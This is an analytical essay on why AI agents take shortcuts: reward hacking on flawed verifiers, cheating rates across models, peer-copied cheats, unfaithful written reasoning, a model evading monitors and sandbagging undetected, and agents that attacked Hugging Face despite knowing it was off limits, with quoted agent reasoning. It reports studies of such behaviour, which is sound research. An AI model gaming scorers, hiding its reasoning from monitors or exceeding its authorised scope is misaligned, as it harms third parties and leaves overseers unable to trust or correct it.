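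But an agent that knew about 2100 and left it out because no test covered it would have written the same rule. Another patch in the training data loaded 400 of the 589 components it should have, and we can't tell from the patch alone whether the agent overlooked the rest or stopped when the tests passed. The 60 wrong patches, 6.9% of those Rajan ran, therefore show how often the tests accepted wrong work, not how often agents took shortcuts.

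Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated helps only a little. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. If models that cheated usually deny it, a denial is weak evidence that the agent made an honest error.

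The user's instruction may also be ambiguous. Suppose the failing test expects 29 days for February 2100. The function correctly returns 28, so the test is wrong. An agent that corrects the test has reasonably interpreted "make the failing tests pass", even if the user wanted it to change only the code. The case that the agent wasn't taking a shortcut is stronger if its interpretation fits the user's purpose as well as the wording, and if it mentions the edit in its final response. The best check is to remove the ambiguity and run the agent again.

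One of Adams and colleagues' training runs jumped over a weekend to about 64% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software problems. The agent had been finding the reference fix in the project's stored history. In a trace they reproduce, the agent openly states that it is searching for a reference implementation, as one would expect if it saw nothing wrong with that. They then added a sentence to the prompt forbidding copied solutions. In early tests, the cheating decreased but did not stop.

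Ambiguity can't explain the runs in which the agent still took the shortcut despite the new sentence, although the agent may have been bad at following instructions. The shortcuts that the new sentence prevented are harder to interpret. The agent may have misread the task at first, or it may have known what the user wanted and ignored it until someone spelled out the rule.

### How common the openings are

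An agent can take a shortcut only if the task allows one. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, checked for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told three frontier models to earn the reward by cheating, without showing them the verifier's code. A model judged the runs, with some human auditing, and identified successful cheats in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers widely use to compare frontier models, 47 of the 89 tasks were open to cheating.

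These counts include only the openings that particular models found, and stronger models find more. When Rajan ran a similar search on 49 software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found openings in 22.4% of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 57.8%. Models also cheat more successfully when they have more information. On another set of 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully in 69.9% of attempts when told to, and in 99.3% when it could also read the verifier's code. The 22% is therefore better read as a rough minimum than as a fixed property of the tasks.

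In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor to construct exploits for ten popular agent benchmarks. On nine of them, its exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. The flaws it exploited included answers the agent could access, scorers that shared a workspace with the agent, and scorers that accepted results the agent could have altered.

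All these searches measure the opportunity to cheat. The models cheated because someone told them to, so the results do not show how often they would cheat when simply given the task.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measured both the ability to find exploits and the tendency to use them unprompted, in models fine-tuned on examples of exploits. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them in a test set of 13 new types. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, and Qwen fewer than 5%.

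### How often agents take them

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan has tested 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the results for some of these models, including those with the highest rates.

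| Model | Runs with cheating | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Fakti.bg |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Fakti.bg |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Fakti.bg |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Fakti.bg |

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 22%, which is a share of tasks, not of runs. A model that almost never cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios might still be able to cheat on a fifth of the command-line tasks, or many more, if told to.

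The rates also depend on the scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, but at 11% it was nearly three times its rate in Gray Swan's test. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, and Grok 78%. In both tests, Opus cheated much less than Grok, and that comparison is more trustworthy than either percentage as a forecast for ordinary use. Rates in Gray Swan's test also differ considerably by developer. The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Models from one developer can still differ widely, as Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash do.

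The forms of cheating Faisal lists are tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared between teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

An auditor deciding whether the deletion was a shortcut or an error would look at what the agent had read beforehand. If an earlier result listed the other team as a user, the agent had the information and went ahead. If nothing it had seen mentioned the other team, the deletion looks more like a mistake, though a check might have prevented it.

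## Whether training for reward produces aggressive tactics

Gray Swan's cheating rates are for finished models, so they can't show whether training for reward caused the cheating. Experiments that change the reward are better evidence.

### How a score selects a tactic

Developers often train agents with a method called GRPO. The model attempts the same task many times, a verifier scores each run, and the training software compares each score with the average for the group. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, a study of small language models trained as agents, give the formula:

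advantage of a run = (its score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Training then makes the text of runs with a positive advantage more likely and the text of runs with a negative advantage less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in a run gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the reasoning or to an action. The formula does not depend on whether the reasoning was true or the action was permitted.

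In a hypothetical case, an agent has to repair a program, and each run earns one point if the tests pass. Finding and fixing the fault, as intended, works 40% of the time, while copying the expected answers into the program works 95% of the time. The agent takes this shortcut in 20 of its first 100 runs.

| Tactic | Runs | Passes | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended route | 80 | 32 | −0.22 |
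| Shortcut | 20 | 19 | +0.88 |

The 32 successes by the intended route get the same positive advantage as the 19 successful shortcuts. But the intended route also produced 48 failures, so on balance training makes that route rarer. The next 100 runs will probably contain more shortcuts, and training on them will favor shortcuts again. The agent doesn't need to plan to cheat or know why the shortcut works, and training would have the same effect on an agent that understood the task perfectly.

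Some methods, such as PPO, give different tokens different credit. PPO, which Wang and colleagues also tested, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect at each point in a run, but those estimates are still based on the same scores.

Training can reinforce a shortcut only if the model already takes it sometimes. This may be why EleutherAI never got high rates of reward hacking when it used reinforcement learning on tasks with flawed verifiers. It measured reward hacking as the gap between the scores from a flawed verifier and a sound one. The gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of it came from honest attempts at the task with buggy code that the flawed verifier accepted.

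### When the shortcut pays

In the invented case, the intended route earns 0.40 points on average and the shortcut earns 0.95. Suppose a monitor catches a share *q* of the shortcuts and deducts one point each time. The shortcut still pays as long as

0.95 − *q* > 0.40

which means until the monitor catches more than 55% of them. If the monitor also cancels the score of any run it catches, catching a little over 28% is enough. False alarms work in the other direction. If the monitor wrongly deducts a point from 10% of honest runs, it has to catch 65% of the shortcuts to make up for it.

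The difficulty of the honest work matters just as much. With the one-point penalty, the break-even rate falls to 15% if the intended route succeeds 80% of the time, and rises to 95% if the task is impossible. Agents are sometimes given impossible tasks. EHO Musings' *Alignment and Reward Hacking (OpenAI/HuggingFace)* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR concluded that at least 30% of the exploits demanded in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in were impossible by the required means. When a model trains on such a task, all the honest runs fail, so any positive advantage goes to runs that cheated.

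### Experiments that change the reward

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* comes close to testing this calculation. It trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, and the penalised copy lost one point for any run that broke a rule, while the other lost nothing. Both copies had the rules in their instructions, and the environment recorded every violation, so the catch rate was 100%. At that rate, following the rules earns more as long as the penalty exceeds the gap in reward between the best rule-breaking run and the best compliant one.

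On the tasks that limited outside requests, the original model committed profitable violations in 12.5% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for the copy trained on task reward alone and none for the penalised copy. The violations increased output. The average amount of completed work was 0.675 for the original, 0.908 for the copy trained on task reward alone and 0.689 for the penalised copy. When the allowance was larger, the penalised copy completed 0.965, compared with 0.834 for the original, so it had learned to do the job better as well as to obey the limit.

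Reward had a different effect in a software repair task, where the score came from reports that the agent could manipulate. Training pushed the reported score almost to its maximum, while the agent did less actual repair.

In one experiment, a model learned to break the rules even though only a quarter of its training tasks were tempting, meaning that a rule-breaking run could beat every compliant run. Early in training, it committed profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts on the limited-request tasks, compared with 81.3% for a model trained only on tempting tasks. After 128 updates, its rate had reached 97.9%. Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break the rules reduced the violations but did not eliminate them.

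This is good evidence that reward can produce rule-breaking, since the copies started out identical and trained on the same kinds of tasks. It is weaker evidence of how much rule-breaking ordinary training produces, because the model is small and its designers made sure that the shortcuts earned reward.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* varies the penalty, while *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) varies whether models can cheat during training. It trains some models on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model can pass by copying in the expected answers or by ending the program before the tests run. It trains other models on a version with every way to cheat blocked. If only the first group goes on to cheat, the cause is the flaws in the problems rather than reinforcement learning in general.

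In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported a larger experiment in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of them malformed or impossible to complete honestly, and called the result "Hacker Opus".

The cheating spread to other graded tasks. Hacker Opus gamed benchmarks in dozens of examples and chose to hack in a simulation of the conditions before the Hugging Face break-in. But outside hacking, benchmarks and grading, it behaved no worse than the regular Opus. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape onto the open internet when someone urged it to.

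The one exception was that Anthropic could get Hacker Opus to do these things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. This is the most informative result because it suggests that the training taught the model to behave differently when it appeared to be graded. To do that, a model has to recognize the signs of grading, which is a kind of contextual understanding, though not the kind its developers wanted. OpenAI calls such behaviour reward-seeking, meaning that the model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI reports that checkpoints of several frontier models, saved partway through training, reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

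Astral Codex Ten's account of Hacker Opus gives examples but no rates, so it can't show how strong the effect was. Anthropic also chose the worst environments on purpose, so the experiment shows what training on a high concentration of flawed tasks can do. It doesn't measure how much of the regular model's cheating comes from the few flawed tasks in its own training.

The misbehaviour sometimes spreads further. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to hack their coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. One guess, from Astral Codex Ten, is that whether misbehaviour spreads this far depends on how the model interprets its cheating. A model that regards a hack as a way to pass its training may have no reason to see itself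 as a villain. MacDiarmid and colleagues had already found some support for this idea. When they told models during training that hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

The blog also discusses a theory from a pseudonymous writer, Nostalgebraist, who separates reflexes from goal-seeking. Reflexes are things a model does without thinking ahead, such as writing in a clickbait style, while goal-seeking takes many planned steps. He expects reflexes to carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, and goal-seeking to stay in the kind of task that rewarded it. If he is right, elaborate cheating would be rarer in everyday work than in tests. His evidence is his own daily use of two models, and a user who doesn't inspect the work closely could miss a lot of cheating.

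### What outcome rewards do to reasoning

An outcome reward is a poor way to teach sound reasoning if every token in a successful run gets the same credit. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues tested this with very small models that had to write out their reasoning before acting. In one game, Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and a bad push can be impossible to undo. Over 200 rounds of training, the average length of the reasoning fell from 307 tokens to 90. In a simpler game, a choice between two options with uncertain payoffs, it fell from 66 to 18. Some runs earned high rewards even though they contained incoherent reasoning or described things that weren't there.

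Shorter reasoning doesn't necessarily mean less understanding, since people also stop talking themselves through a game once they know it. Wang and colleagues therefore trained other copies that didn't write out any reasoning. Reasoning helped in the choice game. On a test with new names for the options, the copy that reasoned succeeded 100% of the time and the copy that didn't succeeded 81% of the time. When the researchers reversed the payoffs, which made the names misleading, the success rates were 68% and 56%.

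In Sokoban, the two copies did about equally well (21% each). When the researchers changed the symbols on the board, the copy without reasoning scored 26% and the copy with reasoning scored 19%. The written reasoning therefore added little to the score in Sokoban, and a reward based on that score did little to preserve the reasoning.

Many training runs also collapsed. The models settled into a few stock phrases, and their results got worse. This repetition was in the wording and didn't involve pressing harder for a reward. The researchers could delay the collapse, and in one game avoid it, by training mainly on the tasks where the model's scores varied most.

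These results show that a reward for success doesn't reliably teach reasoning, but they don't rule out that it can. The models in these games had half a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a frontier model, and each attempt lasted at most five turns.

### Whether the rewarded tactic is aggressive

When reward does select a tactic, that tactic may be patient rather than aggressive. Some evidence associates escalation with failure, not success.

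*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 40 vulnerable web services in a capture-the-flag exercise, where an agent proves it has broken in by retrieving a hidden string called the flag. The harness assigns one agent to each service. If that agent fails, the harness sends another with a summary of what has been tried, up to a limit of 4, 7 or 10 agents. In tests of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, services marked as solved took 1.2 to 1.9 agents on average, depending on the model and the limit, compared with 3.8 to 9.3 for dead ends.

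Rani and colleagues conclude that escalation is a response to uncertainty and seldom leads to recovery. Their harness makes that hard to establish because it stops sending agents after a success and keeps sending them after a failure. Failed chains will therefore be longer even if each new agent has a decent chance of succeeding. Opus used an average of 9.3 agents on its dead ends when the limit was 10, and 3.8 when the limit was 4, so the length of a dead end depended heavily on the limit. The services where Opus reached dead ends may also have been harder.

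The successes are also hard to interpret, because one comparison marks 25 of the 40 services as solved by GPT-5.2, but the main results give the model only 7 correct flags. The researchers tested finished models, so the pattern can't show what behavior training for reward had selected. It is still a useful warning for anyone reading traces, because a long run of escalating attempts may come from an agent that is stuck.

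A successful run can also include unnecessary steps. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) describes an agent that found by step 9 that it could read other customers' orders by changing the order number. It then spent six steps guessing at unrelated addresses before it went back and used the flaw to get the flag. A short successful run isn't necessarily skilful either, because an agent can also get a flag by recalling a published solution, finding one online or guessing. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) checked traces for evidence of a real break-in and could confirm only 62% to 87% of the captured flags.

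A tennis simulation gives a clearer case of reward favouring caution. In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, Mohan (2025) trained an agent that won 98% of its matches against the more challenging simulated opponents, mainly by avoiding errors and prolonging rallies. Mohan had tried to encourage attacking play by adding 0.4 to the reward for winning on an aggressive shot and reducing the deduction for missing one. But the normal deduction for losing a point was 1, and every shot that kept the rally going earned 0.05.

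Mohan attributes the defensive style to the penalty for losing and the greater risk of attacking shots. The published probabilities allow a rough check of this explanation. An aggressive groundstroke wins the point 16% of the time, loses it 15% of the time and otherwise continues the rally. A defensive lob wins the point 6% of the time and loses it 5% of the time. The table gives an agent's expected total reward from a rally if it played only one of these shots throughout, ignoring fatigue, differences in skill and the other bonuses.

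| Reward scheme | Always attack | Always lob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for winning, −1 for losing | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| The same, with the allowances for aggressive shots | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| The same, plus 0.05 for each shot that continues the rally | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The better style changes twice even though the shots stay the same. On this rough calculation, the tiny reward for staying in the rally matters a great deal, because a player who always lobs collects it about eight times per rally. The behaviour that training favours depends on all the rewards and penalties, and on the odds in the environment. In the software example, failure carried no penalty and cheating was the safest way to score, whereas here a reckless shot could lose a point and careful play did better.

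"Aggressive" means something different in tennis, where attacking breaks no rule. The agent also learned from scratch in a small simulation, without first training on human text as a language model does. The example shows that training on reward doesn't always produce aggression, but not how often it does in language models.

### Causes other than the reward

An agent can also act aggressively because of its instructions or something it has just read. The blind goal-directedness that Shayegani and colleagues found in desktop agents could have several causes. EHO Musings argues that two of the patterns they described appeared in the Hugging Face incident: "execution-first bias" (working out how to do something before asking whether to do it) and "thought-action disconnect" (recognizing a problem and going ahead anyway).

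Those labels describe the behaviour but don't explain its cause. Training for task success might produce an execution-first habit, but so might training to follow instructions, or a harness that gives the agent no acceptable way to stop. EHO Musings attributes much of the behaviour to the harness, since the agents had no reason to think they would be rewarded for reporting that a task was impossible. Claude Opus 4 improved greatly when the prompt told it to pause and reflect, which shows that the prompt can change the behaviour without new training.

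*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence for a cause outside training. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, during which the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, never changed. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. The only way to pass that test was to cheat, which the instructions forbade, so an honest agent had to fail it or report it. Some agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked accepted or rejected.

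The share of agents that cheated rose from 4% when the record contained only honest work to 94% when it contained a teammate's accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where an accepted cheat was in view.

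The agents may have copied because the record made copying seem permitted. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another test, agents working alone with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. Telling an agent how its work will be judged can thus change its tactics without any training, much as a change in reward might.

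But permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents still copied after the audit. The record also showed them how to pass a test that every correct solution failed. Vaid found some evidence that this mattered. Showing agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet of code raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, a much smaller effect than that of a full team record.

The effect depended on what the agent could still see, whereas a lesson learned in training would have persisted in every new conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% did. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

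In one experiment, warnings from honest teammates greatly reduced cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning about the faulty test and the rule, and 2 after two. This is some evidence against the idea that the agents didn't understand what they were doing, because the instructions already included the rule and the warning mostly reminded them of it and pointed out the faulty test. The warning worked much less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted, when 82% of agents cheated despite it.

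Peers don't always have a large effect. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents in 60 mixed teams cheated 60.0% of the time with a silent peer and 71.7% with one that encouraged cheating. The agents already cheated often with a silent peer, which left less room for an increase. The peer's message also came only after every agent had run the tests once, and the GPT agents never read it because they submitted as soon as their tests passed.

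These results don't rule out reward as a deeper cause. All of Vaid's models were trained before the experiments, and that training may have made some of them quick to treat an accepted submission as permission. The difference between Claude and the OpenAI models could also come from their training, but Vaid didn't vary that. The experiments do show that the same trained model can cheat almost never or almost always, depending on what it reads. An auditor who finds a shortcut in a trace should therefore check what the agent had seen of other agents' work before blaming the reward.

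The causes of a real incident can be impossible to separate. Anthropic investigated its own models' behaviour in a series of cybersecurity incidents and could not identify a single root cause. It did find that biased reasoning had become less common across successive production models, and it suspects that changes to its training environments caused the decline.

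## What an agent's written reasoning shows about what it understood

An obvious way to find out why an agent took a shortcut is to read the reasons it wrote before acting. Those reasons can relate to the action in at least three ways, but they explain it well in only one of them.

### How the text can relate to the action

Suppose an agent has to order chairs for three rooms that seat 14, 9 and 17 people. It writes "14 + 9 = 23, and 23 + 17 = 40" and orders 40 chairs. The model may have worked out the total in writing and then used it. But a model can also add three small numbers without writing anything, so it may have ordered 40 chairs without relying on the text. We can't tell which happened from a correct run alone.

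Mistakes in the written reasoning are more informative than correct steps. If the agent writes that 14 + 9 = 24, carries the error through to a total of 41 and orders 41 chairs, the number probably came from the written sum. If it writes 41 but orders 40, it got the number some other way.

The text can also misstate what happened. The agent might write that it checked the room sizes twice when the trace shows it opened the list once. Or it might explain a 41st chair as a deliberate spare when it had miscounted. An auditor can catch the false claim about checking by comparing it with the recorded actions, but the trace contains no record of the miscount. Neither statement has to be a lie, since a model may produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the real cause.

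It's often impossible to tell from a single trace which relation holds. A stronger test is to change the written reasoning and let the agent continue from there, which requires new runs.

If an agent writes that a file is out of date, an auditor can conclude that the model had that information at that point in the run, even without knowing what caused its next action. It is harder to establish whether the information affected that action.

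### Answers that the text did not produce

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found many answers that couldn't have come from the reasoning written above them. They asked 205 models to count a row of identical items, such as the letter *a* repeated between commas. Each item adds one to the total without recording it, and because the items are all alike, a note such as "20 so far" can't be tied back to a particular place in the row. Dai and Fan use "task modeling" to mean the ability to keep a running summary of everything that has happened so far, and they propose counting as its simplest case.

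A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Written reasoning did little to help. Across 77 models that could run with or without it, the median change in capacity was zero, even though the median model used 224 times as much text with reasoning on.

Dai and Fan then retrieved stored reasoning from the tests and examined 697 wrong answers. In 434 of them (62%), the answer could not be derived from the written reasoning. Some of this reasoning described a method without doing any arithmetic, broke off early or contradicted the answer. In other cases it confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began.

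Correct answers could be just as unconnected to the written reasoning. Of 80 correct answers on rows longer than the model's capacity, 30 came with no counting. One model, given 198 items, abandoned its tally at 93, wrote that it would "settle on 198", and was right, so its answer must have come from somewhere other than the tally. Another model miscounted a row of 37, well within its capacity, after writing that it had made multiple checks, none of which appear in its text.

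The 62% covers only wrong answers, on a task where writing things down helps unusually little, so it does not estimate how often written reasoning is empty in general. When Dai and Fan sorted the same 697 traces by their main fault, they put only 104 in the group where the answer was detached from the text outright. In the largest group, with 247 traces, the model did count, but it counted its own copy of the row, which often ran past the true end or stopped at a round number. In those cases the text may well have produced the wrong answer.

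Some providers also return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so a step missing from the summary may have been in the original. And a language model helped label the traces, using a fixed set of rules.

The model that claimed multiple checks is the most useful warning for someone auditing an agent, because agents often report verifying their work.

### What models leave out

Written reasoning can be accurate in what it states and still omit something that mattered. One way researchers can test for this is to ask a model the same question with and without a note that suggests an answer. If the note changes the answer but the written reasoning never mentions the note, the model has failed to disclose what influenced it.

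In 57 of Dai and Fan's traces, the model similarly named a number before checking it, but without a planted note, and every later check agreed with that number. A reader could mistake these checks for the source of the answer.

The most important omissions in an agent's written reasoning concern misbehaviour. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured "covert actions". They defined these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Training o3 to reason about rules against scheming reduced its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI acknowledged that the results relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. It is hard to tell from an action alone whether an omission was deliberate, so a model that wrote less about its intentions might look more honest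 than it was.

A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour was harder to detect from its reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The technology site Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as calling the overall decline "substantial".

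OpenAI gives reasons not to overinterpret these findings. They come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, so it suspects the risk is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests.

Fewer violations would be an improvement, but the remaining ones would be no easier to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the limits of monitoring.

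Astra writes less about some things, but according to Transformer, an AI news publication, it mentioned much more often than Sol that it was being evaluated. This shows that Astra often recognizes a test, but the higher count could mean either that it recognizes tests more often than Sol or that it is more likely to write that down. OpenAI revised its system card to emphasize that its measure of such thinking covers only what the model puts into words.

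Reduced disclosure matters most when a trace says nothing about a rule the agent broke. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the agents that break a rule have noticed it, and that agents which haven't noticed it never mention it. If an older model mentions a rule it has noticed 80% of the time, the probability that a silent agent had noticed is:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

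If a newer model mentions such rules only 40% of the time, the probability that a silent agent knew the rule rises to 38%, so silence is weaker evidence that it didn't know. A trace that does mention the rule is as informative as before.

### When a task needs the text

The case for reading a model's written reasoning is still strong. Before Astra's release, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor" in a post about whether models can control it. The main argument is that hard problems have too many steps for a model to keep track of without writing some of them down. Much of OpenAI's monitoring system relies on that assumption, according to Transformer.

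Dai and Fan found support for it when they replaced counting with a task whose steps have names. They gave models a history of swaps among four objects and asked where the objects ended up. A model can write down the position after each swap and find its place again, which it can't do in a row of identical letters. Of the 13 models tested, 12 could follow longer histories with reasoning on than with it off, and the median improvement was 4.6-fold. Reasoning barely changed their counting capacity.

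An experiment on one model, gemma-4-26b, gives more direct evidence that the written reasoning determined the answers, even when the model's internal state was misleading. Dai and Fan let the model read one history of swaps, then replaced part of its internal state with the state from a different history. Without written reasoning, the model's answers matched the other history in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the version of the test, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit. With written reasoning, the model went back over the history and undid the edit in 38 of 39 cases. The experiment used small puzzles, though, and no one has shown that the result holds for an agent halfway through a week-long programming task.

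If this argument is right, the value of written reasoning depends on how much planning the shortcut takes. An agent that breaks into another company's servers over several days probably has to write down plans, results and passwords, but it can add a special case for February 2024 in one line without writing anything about it first. An auditor can therefore infer the least from missing reasoning when the shortcut is simple, as in the calendar example.

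Researchers who value this evidence worry about losing it. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Transformer that being able to monitor models' reasoning "has no good substitute now". OpenAI says Astra's results show the need for ways of auditing alignment that don't depend on what the model writes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents wrote at length about what they were doing, and outside investigators could read much of it.

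*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. It covers agents that OpenAI had been testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

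The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, often millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could compare what an agent told others with what it wrote in its own reasoning.

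### What the agents wanted

The agents hoped that Hugging Face might hold information about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that stealing answers was not the agents' main motive. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete through the specified flaw, and within hours the agents had worked out how to produce valid flags without it. But they had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained another way.

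They were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI did not use a scorer that read transcripts, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

To study motives more systematically, the investigators had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. The labellers marked 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other runs, 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 in helping other agents. When the labellers had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other runs for about 30%.

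The agents' behaviour fits what they wrote. They put enormous effort into getting past a check that didn't exist, which makes sense only if they believed it did. An agent that had a valid flag and expected no further check would have had little reason to keep working.

In at least one case, the written discussion also seems to have changed what an agent did. The agent asked the others whether to email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access. The first agent wrote that it would not send the email, and it appears not to have done so.

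The agents also didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning from the scorer, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. One agent wondered whether anyone was logging its thoughts. Their reasoning is therefore somewhat easier to take at face value than text an agent wrote for an audience.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each wanted only a high score for itself. But many of these agents believed that the scorer would reject their work anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't show whether reward produced any of these motives.

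### What the agents knew

The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues ran automated searches over samples of 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether the agents understood that they were exceeding their task. Agents often wrote that their own or other agents' conduct was unintended. The searches found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

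One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another continued the attack but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Still, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack joined in. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no way to report and didn't look for one.

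This is different from what happened in ka59, where Claude Opus 4.7 misunderstood what a click did and had no rule to break. The Hugging Face agents misunderstood how OpenAI would score them but knew what they were allowed to do. Correcting their misunderstanding might have prevented the attack, because they could have just submitted their flags, although that would still have been cheating. Many of them already knew that Hugging Face was off limits, so a reminder would have told them nothing new.

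These agents lacked contextual understanding if that includes acting on what one knows. But saying that they "didn't understand" would be misleading, because it suggests that they didn't know about the limit.

The evidence for what the agents knew is stronger than the evidence for why they went ahead. If an agent writes that its user has authorized only one server, it plainly has that information. If it adds that the task is impossible and its peers are doing the same, those may be its real reasons, or it might have continued anyway. Vaid's experiments on copied cheating make peer influence plausible, but they can't show why a particular agent went ahead in July.

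### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues list many limits on their work. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could not run the internal model that carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to request it.

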